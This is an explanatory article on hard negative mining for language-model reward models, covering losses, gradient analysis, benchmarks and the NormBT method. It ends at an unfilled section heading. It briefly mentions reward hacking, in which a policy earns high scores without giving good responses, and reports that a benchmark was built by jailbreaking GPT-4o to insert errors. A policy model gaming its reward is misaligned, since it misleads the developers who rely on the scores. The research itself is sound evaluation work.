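# Hard negative mining for reward models: selection, training, gains in discrimination and surface shortcuts

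## Reward models, hard negatives and the tests of discrimination

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that represents how good the response is. Developers of large language models train it on judgements made by people or by another language model, then use its scores in place of those judgements, which would be too slow and costly to collect for every output. During training, the model is given a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to score the better one higher. Hard negative mining means picking or writing worse responses that are difficult to tell from the better ones. It is used because a model trained only to tell good answers from gibberish can get every comparison right without learning what separates two decent answers, and in use it will mostly have to score decent answers.

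A reward model's scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model (the policy) so that its responses earn higher scores. In Best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the policy. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has unit tests, developers can often do without a learned score. General conversation has no such check, so it still depends on learned reward models, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the scores are poor, RLHF can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good.

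### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, which is the negative. The labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a different annotator would have reversed many of the labels.

To build the model, developers usually take a language model and swap its last layer for a linear layer that outputs one number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). What turns two such numbers into a prediction is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. The probability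 that the chosen response is the better one is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ is the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero, where the model gives each response a probability of 0.5. It is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 3.049 at −3. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt would not change it. A score of 4.5 therefore has no meaning alone, and comparing it with a score for another prompt is risky.

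*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides a real pair to which the formula can be applied. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differed by one word. The correct one described the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum "superposition", and the wrong one said "entanglement" instead. The correct answer scored 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the margin is 0.01, the probability $\sigma(0.01)$ is 0.5025, and the loss is 0.688. The model ranked the pair correctly, but the probability is barely above chance. Liu and colleagues then lengthened the wrong answer with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and its score rose to 4.66. The model now ranked the wrong answer higher, with a margin of −0.18, a probability of 0.455 and a loss of 0.787.

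Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself on preference pairs, without a reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The log ratio measures how much more probable the response is under the policy $\pi$ than under the reference model $\pi_{ref}$ from which training started. Research on both reward models and DPO uses hard negatives, but results on policies trained with DPO are not results on reward models and need separate treatment.

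### Several negatives at once

The Bradley-Terry loss belongs to a wider family. A contrastive loss raises the score of one positive example relative to any number of negatives. With a chosen response $y_c$ and $K$ rejected responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{K} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_k)}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the chosen response out of all $K+1$ candidates. The standard reward-model loss is a contrastive loss with one negative. When $K = 1$, the sum has a single term, the fraction becomes the Bradley-Terry probability, and the loss is again $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

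The loss can include both wrong answers about the cat at once. The correct answer then gets a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.01} + e^{0.18})$, or 0.314, slightly below the one in three expected from random guessing, and the loss is 1.159. The two negatives share a denominator, whereas separate Bradley-Terry terms would compare the correct answer with each negative independently. This difference affects how strongly each negative influences the model's updates during training.

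In other fields, the score in a contrastive loss is often a similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the negatives are often the other examples in the same training batch. Using those examples as negatives makes little sense for a reward model, because a response written for another prompt is off topic, which any model can detect.

### Four senses of "hard"

People who write about hard negatives do not always mean the same thing by "hard". At least four meanings are in use:

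- the current model gives the pair a small margin, so the two scores nearly tie;
- the current model misranks the pair, so the margin is negative;
- the true quality gap is small, and a careful judge would call it close;
- the two responses are close in wording, or in the vectors by which the model represents them.

These four measurements can disagree completely. In an invented example, the prompt is "How many chambers does the human heart have?" and the chosen response is "The human heart has four chambers: two atria and two ventricles." Suppose a reward model that overrates long, formatted answers gives this response a score of 2.0.

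| Rejected response | Score | Margin | The only sense in which it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctors disagree, and the number changes with age." | 1.9 | 0.1 | small margin |
| A page of headings and bullet points on circulation that puts the number at three | 3.1 | −1.1 | misranked |
| "Four." | 0.6 | 1.4 | small true quality gap |
| "The human heart has five chambers: two atria and two ventricles." | −0.5 | 2.5 | close in wording |

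The first answer is plainly bad and looks nothing like the chosen one, yet the model scores the two almost equally. The bulleted page is just as wrong, and the model scores it well above the chosen answer. "Four." is correct and only a bit curt, so a person might hesitate between it and the chosen answer, but the model separates them clearly. The last answer differs from the chosen one by a single word, and the model easily ranks it lower. Mining this set by edit distance would select that last answer, while mining by misranking would select the bulleted page.

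One link between the senses can be proved, though. If the score is a linear function of the model's final-layer vector, $r = w \cdot h$ plus a constant, the margin is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, and its size cannot exceed $\|w\| \, \|h_c - h_r\|$. The margin must therefore be small when the two vectors nearly coincide. The converse does not hold, because two distant vectors can still score alike if their difference is orthogonal to $w$. Similar wording does not guarantee either similar vectors or a small margin. The five-chamber answer shares almost every word with the chosen one, but a margin of 2.5 means that the model's vectors for the two must be some distance apart.

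At least one large project treats the first two senses differently in deciding how much data to add. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested their reward model on pairs that people had labelled and used the results to decide where to gather more data. They computed the Bradley-Terry probability $p$ for each labelled pair, then retrieved eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool if the model had misranked it ($p \le 0.5$), and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up. Under that rule, the four heart answers would bring in four, eight, two and one similar pairs respectively. A pair that the model narrowly misranks brings in twice as much new data as one that it narrowly ranks correctly.

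The closer a rejected response is in quality to the chosen one, the more likely it is to be a false negative, a response labelled as worse that is actually as good or better.

### Where the practice comes from

Hard negative mining is older than reward models. *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear early account of mining in rounds. The task was entity linking, which here meant finding the Wikipedia article, among 5.7 million, that a name in a text refers to. One network turned the mention and its context into a vector, another did the same for each article, and the cosine between the two vectors served as the score. Gillick and colleagues first trained the networks with a contrastive loss on batches of 100 mention-article pairs, using the other articles in each batch as negatives. Comparing the name with the title is usually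 enough to reject a random article, so this training did little to make the model use the context, which it needs to distinguish the footballer Jorge Costa from Costa Coffee.

To mine hard negatives, they encoded all the mentions and articles in the training data with the current model, retrieved the ten nearest articles for each mention, and kept as negatives every article that ranked above the correct one. They added these to the training set, resumed training on a mixture of random and hard negatives, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each round produced fewer new negatives than the last. "Hard" here means misranked, the second sense in the list.

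Gillick and colleagues explained that this worked because each mention has exactly one correct article, so any other article that ranks highly must be wrong. They warned that in paraphrasing or image captioning, a negative found this way could be an unlabelled positive. The warning applies fully to reward models, because open-ended responses to a prompt are much more like captions than like Wikipedia articles.

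Two other lines of work used different senses of "hard". Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained the face-recognition system FaceNet (2015) on triplets of a photograph, a second photograph of the same person and one of someone else. They favoured "semi-hard" triplets, in which the stranger's photograph is further from the first than the matching one is, but by less than the required margin, because the hardest negatives could make the model collapse early in training. This is the small-margin sense, but it deliberately excludes misranked cases. In 2020 work on contrastive learning, Robinson and colleagues sampled negatives with a probability that grows with their similarity to the example in the model's own representation. This is the fourth sense, closeness in representation. People therefore already disagreed over what counts as hard when they began to train reward models on pairs.

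### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Testing whether hard negatives help requires measuring discrimination, which is how often a reward model scores the better response above the worse one, especially when the two are similar. Most of the measurements come from three public tests.

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first general test of this kind. Each item is a prompt with a verified chosen and rejected response. The model scores both and wins the item if the chosen one comes out higher, so random scoring gets 50%. The items fall into four categories:

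- Chat (358 items) often sets a strong language model against a weak one, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the much smaller Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456 items) contains pairs with similar ratings and pairs designed to fool a judge, such as a polished response that answers a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.
- Safety (740 items) tests both directions: refusals of dangerous requests should win, and so should helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound alarming.
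- Reasoning (1,431 items) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and correct with incorrect solutions to maths problems.

The original RewardBench release had a fifth part, made up of older preference test sets and counted at half weight. Many later tables omit it, so RewardBench averages from 2024 and 2026 may not cover the same parts.

RewardBench has become a less informative test of reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with a gain on newer tests. Some models improved on those tests, some got worse and some stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were built on the same base model, directly or through one intermediate model, or had very similar training data. A difference of one or two points near the top of RewardBench is weak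 evidence that one model is better than another.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be harder than the original RewardBench. The team wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users, to avoid overlap with the tests used on finished policies. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following (obeying a constraint like "answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the model must score the correct one above all three, so random scoring gets 25%.

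Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are not directly comparable, because the first tests a model on pairs of responses and the second mostly on sets of four, where the model must rank the correct response above three wrong ones. Suppose a model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 80% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would get only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the sets right. The true figure would usually be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response and so are not independent. (This is also why chance is one in four rather than one in eight.) Even so, a model can do well on pairs and poorly on sets of four. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

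Prompts in the ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many correct answers. A model earns credit when every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and also when the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. This is the only part of these tests that measures the size of a margin as well as its sign. It is particularly relevant to hard negative mining because a model trained to find a difference in every close pair may start to score "red" well above "green". The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

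### RM-Bench and its grid of styles

When a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one writes the rejected response, a reward model can pick the right one by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench to prevent this. It has 1,327 pairs of responses across chat, safety, maths and code, and GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of them. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into otherwise sound answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly and kept one response that passed the automatic check and one that failed. Only the harmful replies to dangerous prompts came from a different, uncensored model.

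GPT-4o then produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, bullet points). In the chat domain, the chosen responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles, respectively. Comparing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives a 3 by 3 grid of nine comparisons per pair.

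A toy scorer makes the arithmetic visible. Let correct content add 1.0 to the margin, and let each step up in style be worth 0.8 to whichever response has it. Take the sigmoid of the resulting margin as the share of pairs ranked correctly. The grid, in per cent, is then:

| Chosen response | vs concise rejected | vs detailed rejected | vs Markdown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 73 | 55 | 35 |
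| Detailed | 86 | 73 | 55 |
| Markdown | 93 | 86 | 73 |

The easy score, 88, is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer also has the richer style. The normal score, 73, is the average of the diagonal cells, where the styles match. The hard score, 48, is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The overall score is the mean of these three scores, about 70.

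These invented numbers are close to a real model's scores. In 2024 the best entry on RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, for an average of 70.1%. A scorer blind to both content and style would get 50% on all three splits, and one that used content alone would get roughly the same score on each. A score below 50% therefore requires a systematic push towards the wrong answer, and the only intended change between the diagonal and the hard cells is in style. The model does detect errors, since it scores 74.7% when styles match, but on the hard split style outweighs that signal. Its hard scores in maths and code were 28.4% and 30.7%.

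The inference from the grid assumes that the rewrites preserve the content, but a short summary could drop the error that made a response wrong. More importantly, a high hard score can reflect a preference for plain answers rather than skill at detecting errors. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, scored 57.5 on easy, 67.6 on normal and 69.4 on hard in the same 2024 table. It was the only one of the top 20 models whose hard score beat its easy score, which suggests such a preference. A model without style bias would have similar scores on all three, and the normal score is the better guide to how well a model judges content.

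### Scores in 2026

All three tests were easier for the best models in 2026 than when they came out.

| Test | Chance level | Best score in an earlier table | Scores in 2026 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (four categories) | 50% | 90.8 (2024) | 93.6; an aggregator lists 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1 (2025) | 85.0; an aggregator lists 92.1 |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 70.1 (2024) | 96.0 |

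On RewardBench, category scores are more informative than the average. In the comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the best model averages 93.6, and its lowest category score is 89.7, on Chat Hard. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the first 2024 table, scored 76.8 in that category. Subtle pairs are still the hardest, but models now handle them much better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had already listed a 70-billion-parameter open model with a higher average, 95.1, in 2025.

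On RewardBench 2, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a score of 85.0 for a general language model that judges responses with the help of written evaluation instructions. In the same comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, part of the series that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, scored 84.1, within a point of a judge more than three times its size. The 85.0 should not be called the best result of the year, because Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists a 92.1. However, the page does not name the model, so that figure should carry little weight until someone can trace it.

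Scores still vary widely by domain. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that judges responses against learned written criteria scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork reward model. On safety, however, the method scores 72.4 and Skywork 96.7. Domain scores are therefore a better first check than the average for finding out what a model has learned from a set of hard negatives.

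Scores on RM-Bench have changed the most. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists a variant of the same Skywork model at 97.6 on easy, 96.9 on normal and 93.5 on hard, so style bias on this test is not an inherent limit of reward models. But the paper also includes an ordinary reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on a widely used public preference dataset, that scores 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4, almost exactly the pattern of 2024. The Skywork series drew on 26 million curated pairs, while most experiments on hard negatives use far less data and start from models much closer to the Gemma model. The baseline matters as much as the gain, because a model that scores 42.4 on the hard split can improve by ten points and one that scores 93.5 cannot.

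## Choosing the loss: how strongly a hard pair changes the model

A model may learn little from a hard pair in its training data. For each batch of pairs, training computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, so a pair with a tiny gradient barely changes the model. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the gradient depends on two factors, one of which makes it smaller for close pairs.

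### Prediction error and representation distance

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - 1$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,(1 - \sigma(m)) \, \nabla_\theta m$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The first factor, $1 - \sigma(m)$, is the prediction error, the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. It is 0.5 at a tie, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.953 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence therefore have little further effect.

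Accounts of the loss often cover only the error factor, which keeps rising towards 1 as the ranking gets worse. On prediction error alone, a near tie therefore counts for about half as much as a badly misranked pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the factor "a form of implicit hard-example mining" but is slightly off in describing the gradient as largest when the two scores are similar.

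The second factor, $\nabla_\theta m$, measures how much the margin responds to a change in the parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that it depends heavily on representation distance, the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for the two responses. The clearest case is the score layer, the final linear layer with weights $w$. With $h_c$ and $h_r$ as the two vectors, the margin is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is simply $h_c - h_r$. The size of the gradient at this layer is then exactly

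$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{BT}\| = (1 - \sigma(m)) \, \|h_c - h_r\|$$

Suppose the model ranks one pair correctly with a margin of 2, and the two vectors are 10 apart. The error is 0.119 and the gradient is 1.19. The model misranks a second pair with a margin of −0.5, and those vectors are 1 apart. The error is 0.622 and the gradient is 0.62. The correctly ranked pair therefore changes the score layer almost twice as much as the misranked pair, despite its smaller error.

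The effect on the margins is even more uneven. A step of size $\eta$ along this gradient changes the pair's own margin by $\eta (1 - \sigma(m)) \|h_c - h_r\|^2$, which scales with the square of the distance. With a step size of 0.01, the first margin rises from 2 to about 2.12 and the second from −0.5 to −0.494. If nothing else in the model changed, the close pair would need about 90 such steps to reach a margin of zero. Close pairs can therefore be undertrained even after being selected.

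For the rest of the network (the backbone), Xie and colleagues derived only an upper bound on the size of its updates. They assumed that the two vectors' sensitivities to the backbone's parameters differ by at most a constant times the distance between the vectors. Under that assumption, close pairs cannot produce large updates, but distant pairs do not necessarily produce them either. The assumption could fail, since the network might map two different texts to nearly the same vector through different intermediate computations.

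Their measurements are better evidence than the bound. In gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the correlation between the full $\|\nabla_\theta m\|$ and representation distance was 0.928. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the start of reward-model training and 0.932 later. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradient rose with distance within each group.

Among RewardBench's categories, Reasoning had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of its pairs are nearly identical pieces of code. In one pair, the two functions differ by a single letter. The correct function finds the largest prime factor of a number $n$ by checking whether each divisor $j$ is prime, whereas the buggy version checks $n$ itself. The task guarantees that $n$ is not prime, so the buggy function always returns 1. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss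 ranked this pair wrongly.

### Whether the distance factor is a flaw

Xie and colleagues call the influence of distance spurious. There is a respectable case on the other side, which comes from the statistics of experimental design. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied which pairs are worth paying people to label. They used Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down a parameter. With the vectors held fixed, the Fisher information that one pair gives about the score layer is

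$$p(1-p)\,(h_c - h_r)(h_c - h_r)^\top$$

where $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. Its overall size (the trace of the matrix) is $p(1-p)$ times the squared distance, or 10.5 for the distant pair in the example and 0.235 for the close one. By this measure the distant pair is about 45 times as informative, and the larger update looks deserved.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a pair gives information about $w$ only along the direction $h_c - h_r$. Thousands of comparisons between refusals and harmful answers could determine the weight on whatever distinguishes a refusal and still leave the model unable to tell `isPrime(j)` from `isPrime(n)`. Shen and colleagues also recommend maximising the determinant of the total information, which favours sets of pairs that cover many directions. Their formula treats the vectors as known, but reward-model training usually changes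 the backbone too, and may have to move two nearly identical vectors apart before the score layer can use the difference.

A strong update is useful if the vectors are far apart because one response is right and the other wrong, but if they are far apart because only one has bullet points, the same update teaches the model to reward bullet points. The distance alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

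### How NormBT reweights the pairs

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, a modified loss that divides out the representation distance. Ideally, each pair's weight would be $1/\|\nabla_\theta m\|$, which would make the gradient's norm equal to the prediction error. Computing that weight would take an extra backward pass for every pair, so they instead use $1/\|h_c - h_r\|$, the inverse of the representation distance, which the forward pass already provides.

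A stop-gradient then makes the training procedure treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Otherwise, the model could reduce its loss by pushing the two vectors apart, which would shrink the weight without improving the model's rankings.

The last ingredient is a running mean. The vectors' overall scale drifts during training, so raw inverse distances would make every update grow or shrink together. NormBT multiplies each weight by $\mu_t$, a moving average of the distances in recent batches:

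$$\tilde{w} = \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\mu_t}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NormBT} = -\,\tilde{w}\,\log \sigma(m)$$

$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.9\,\mu_t + 0.1\,\hat{\mu}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the mean distance in the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at the average distance gets a weight of about 1, and a pair at a tenth of that distance gets about 10.

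If the running mean is 5.5, the two pairs from the example come out as follows at the score layer:

| | Margin 2, distance 10 | Margin −0.5, distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.119 | 0.622 |
| Gradient, ordinary loss | 1.19 | 0.62 |
| NormBT weight | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Gradient, NormBT | 0.66 | 3.42 |
| Change in margin after one step of 0.01, ordinary loss | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| Change in margin after one step of 0.01, NormBT | 0.066 | 0.034 |

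The misranked pair now has the larger gradient, by the same ratio as the prediction errors. Its margin still moves less than the distant pair's, because a step of the same size changes the margin less when the difference vector is short. Equalising the change in margin would mean dividing by the squared distance, which would give near-duplicates enormous weight.

Near-duplicates are a weak point for NormBT even without mining. Suppose two responses differ only in punctuation, with vectors 0.05 apart, a margin of about zero, and an essentially random label. The ordinary loss gives this pair a gradient of 0.025, so it has little effect on the model. NormBT raises the gradient to about 2.75, more than four times that of the distant pair. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their training sets exclude pairs with identical ratings. Negatives mined for closeness would include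 many more pairs like this, so their labels would need more checking before training with NormBT.

### Measured gains from NormBT

The main experiment compared NormBT with the ordinary loss in four settings, which combined two small base models with two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. One set came from Unified-Feedback, which pools many public datasets, and the other from Skywork, a curated collection. Each table cell shows the RewardBench score with the ordinary loss, then with NormBT.

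| Base model and training data | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 → 80.71 | 40.35 → 39.80 | 72.25 → 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 → 76.93 | 49.89 → 49.78 | 74.70 → 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.46 → 80.71 | 73.36 → 73.46 | 78.63 → 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Skywork | 67.05 → 74.60 | 78.29 → 78.73 | 80.31 → 81.48 |

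(The paper prints 75.24 as the second baseline average, but the four category scores in that row average 74.70.)

Reasoning improved in all four settings, by 3.3 to 7.6 points. In the first setting, reasoning accounts for the whole rise in the average, since the small changes in the other categories cancel out. Xie and colleagues found that, among the pairs on which the two losses disagreed, NormBT had its clearest advantage on those with a small representation distance, as the derivation predicts.

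Reweighting by distance changed the Chat Hard score by about half a point at most, so it does little about the polished wrong answers in that category. Keeping the ordinary loss and the same gemma model but training on the Skywork pairs instead of Unified-Feedback raised the score from 40.35 to 73.36. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the sources of that collection include a set of about 8,000 pairs whose rejected responses are well formed but contain specific errors. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the 33-point gain can't be attributed to those pairs alone, but no change of loss in these experiments produced a gain close to that size.

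To measure how much results varied between runs, Xie and colleagues trained five models with each loss on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. Reasoning rose by 5.16 ± 2.13 points and the average by 1.46 ± 0.61, where the ± figures are the stated uncertainties. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The smallest of the four single-run gains, 3.25, is not much larger than the noise.

The gains were smaller on the harder benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the hard score rose from 29.49 to 32.46, the normal score rose by about one point, and the easy score fell by 0.78. The hard score is still far below chance, so the richer style of the wrong answers still misled the model in most comparisons. The code score did not improve (50.19 before, 50.05 after), which is surprising given the gains on RewardBench's code-heavy Reasoning category. One possible explanation is that RM-Bench pairs separately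 sampled programs, which may differ much more than a program and a copy with one bug.

NormBT raised the average RewardBench 2 score from 30.08 to 34.17. The largest gain was in precise instruction following, where the score rose from 23.75, just below chance, to 31.87. These reward models are weak by 2026 standards, and the experiments don't show whether NormBT would improve a strong one.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether better ranking leads to better choices in Best-of-N sampling. They used the gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback to select responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 402. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the selected responses in place of human judges. The NormBT model's selections scored higher than those of every baseline, and adding NormBT to each baseline improved it. However, the scoring model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback.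 If that data favors some surface feature, the scoring model and the tested models may well both favor it too. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning.

### What the ablations leave standing

The ablations, all with gemma-2b-it and Unified-Feedback, compare NormBT with simpler remedies and with incomplete versions of itself.

| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
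| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| with gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| with layer normalization | 73.22 | 72.25 |
| with batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization | 74.40 | 72.23 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity for distance | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| NormBT with distance between average-pooled vectors | 70.97 | 69.68 |
| NormBT without the running mean | 65.04 | 67.78 |

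Gradient clipping, which caps unusually large updates, achieves about half of the Reasoning gain in this single run. Layer normalization rescales each vector before the score layer but does not remove the differences in distance between pairs. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the sum-to-zero method, which pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero, to reduce over-optimization. The paper traces over-optimization to excessive spread in the sizes of the model's internal vectors. The method restrains extreme scores across a batch but does not rebalance one pair against another.

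Experiments that remove or replace parts of NormBT support the derivation. The score layer takes the last token's vector as input, so the gradient contains the distance between the two responses' last-token vectors, and replacing that distance with another measure of similarity removes the benefit. Removing the running mean makes NormBT much worse than the ordinary loss, but part of that drop may be a learning-rate effect. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which multiplying every gradient by a constant is the same as changing the learning rate. Many developers use Adam-type optimizers, which largely cancel a constant rescaling, but the relative weights of pairs within a batch would still affect them.

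NormBT reweights existing pairs, and none of these experiments mined negatives. The results show that a loss can make too little use of close pairs, but they don't show how much mined pairs would add.

### Losses that change the error factor

Developers have more often tried to strengthen hard pairs through the error factor. Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, multiplies a pair's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ a positive constant, so that pairs the model already ranks well count for even less. Developers can also divide the margin inside the sigmoid by a temperature $T$. The error factor for a margin of −0.5 is 5.2 times the factor for a margin of 2 when $T = 1$, and 41 times when $T = 0.5$.

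*Skywork-Reward* directly compares such losses on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The RewardBench averages were 93.8 for the ordinary loss, 93.7 with a temperature and 93.6 for focal loss. Focal loss did best on Chat Hard, with 91.8 against 91.4, but the difference is about two of the category's 456 pairs. Four other losses designed to widen the margin also had lower averages than the ordinary loss, as did a version that tempered the logarithm.

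The temperature result is unsurprising, because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. Halving the temperature has the same effect on the loss as doubling every score, and the score layer can undo it by learning smaller weights. Focal loss changes the shape of the loss in a way that rescaling cannot undo, but it also emphasises mislabelled pairs, because a good model's ranking strongly contradicts their labels. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) still uses a focal Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature. Its controlled baselines use the same loss, so its gains are evidence for the paper's new architecture and have no bearing on the choice of loss.

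### Temperature with several negatives

Temperature has an additional role when one chosen response competes with several rejected ones. The contrastive loss then divides every score by a temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating it. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out the gradient for this kind of loss. If $P_k$ is the probability that the loss assigns to negative $k$, then

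$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_k} = \frac{P_k}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k P_k$$

The upward pressure on the chosen score equals the total downward pressure on the negatives, and each negative's share of that total is

$$\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

For three negatives with scores of 1.8, 0 and −1, the shares are:

| Negative's score | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
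|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 44% | 82% | 97% |
| 0 | 31% | 13% | 3% |
| −1 | 25% | 5% | under 1% |

Under the contrastive loss, each negative's share does not depend on the chosen response's score. With separate Bradley-Terry terms it does, because the gradient from each term levels off as its error approaches 1. With a chosen score of 2, separate terms would give the hardest negative 73% of the total. If the chosen score were −2, so that the model misranked all three pairs, that share would fall to 38%, whereas the contrastive loss at a temperature of 1 would still give it 82%. The contrastive loss's shared denominator therefore does some hard negative mining within whatever set of negatives it receives.

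Wang and Liu tested extreme temperatures on image networks. As the temperature approaches zero, only the highest-scoring negative counts, and a network trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows very large, all negatives count equally, and the network did much worse than with the ordinary loss. But its results became competitive when they combined equal weighting with explicit selection of hard negatives. Mining and a low temperature both give hard negatives more influence, and Wang and Liu found that relatively high temperatures suit a loss that already selects hard negatives.

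A low temperature also pushed apart images of the same class, because the loss treated every other image as a negative and pushed the most similar ones away hardest. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) accordingly uses a low temperature for the finest class distinctions and a higher one for broad classes. The equivalent danger in a reward model is a false negative, a good response wrongly treated as a bad one. It should score highly, so at a temperature of 0.5 it could account for nearly all the gradient.

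Temperature does not remove the distance factor either. At the score layer, each negative contributes a vector of size $P_k \|h_c - h_k\| / \tau$. Suppose the negative that scored 1.8 is 1 away from the chosen response and the other two are 10 away. At a temperature of 1, the hardest negative has 82% of the gradient on the scores but only about 31% of the summed vector sizes, while the easy negative that scored 0 has 51%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the hardest negative's share of the summed sizes to 76%, but it also increases exposure to false negatives.

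### An added contrastive loss: Chen and colleagues

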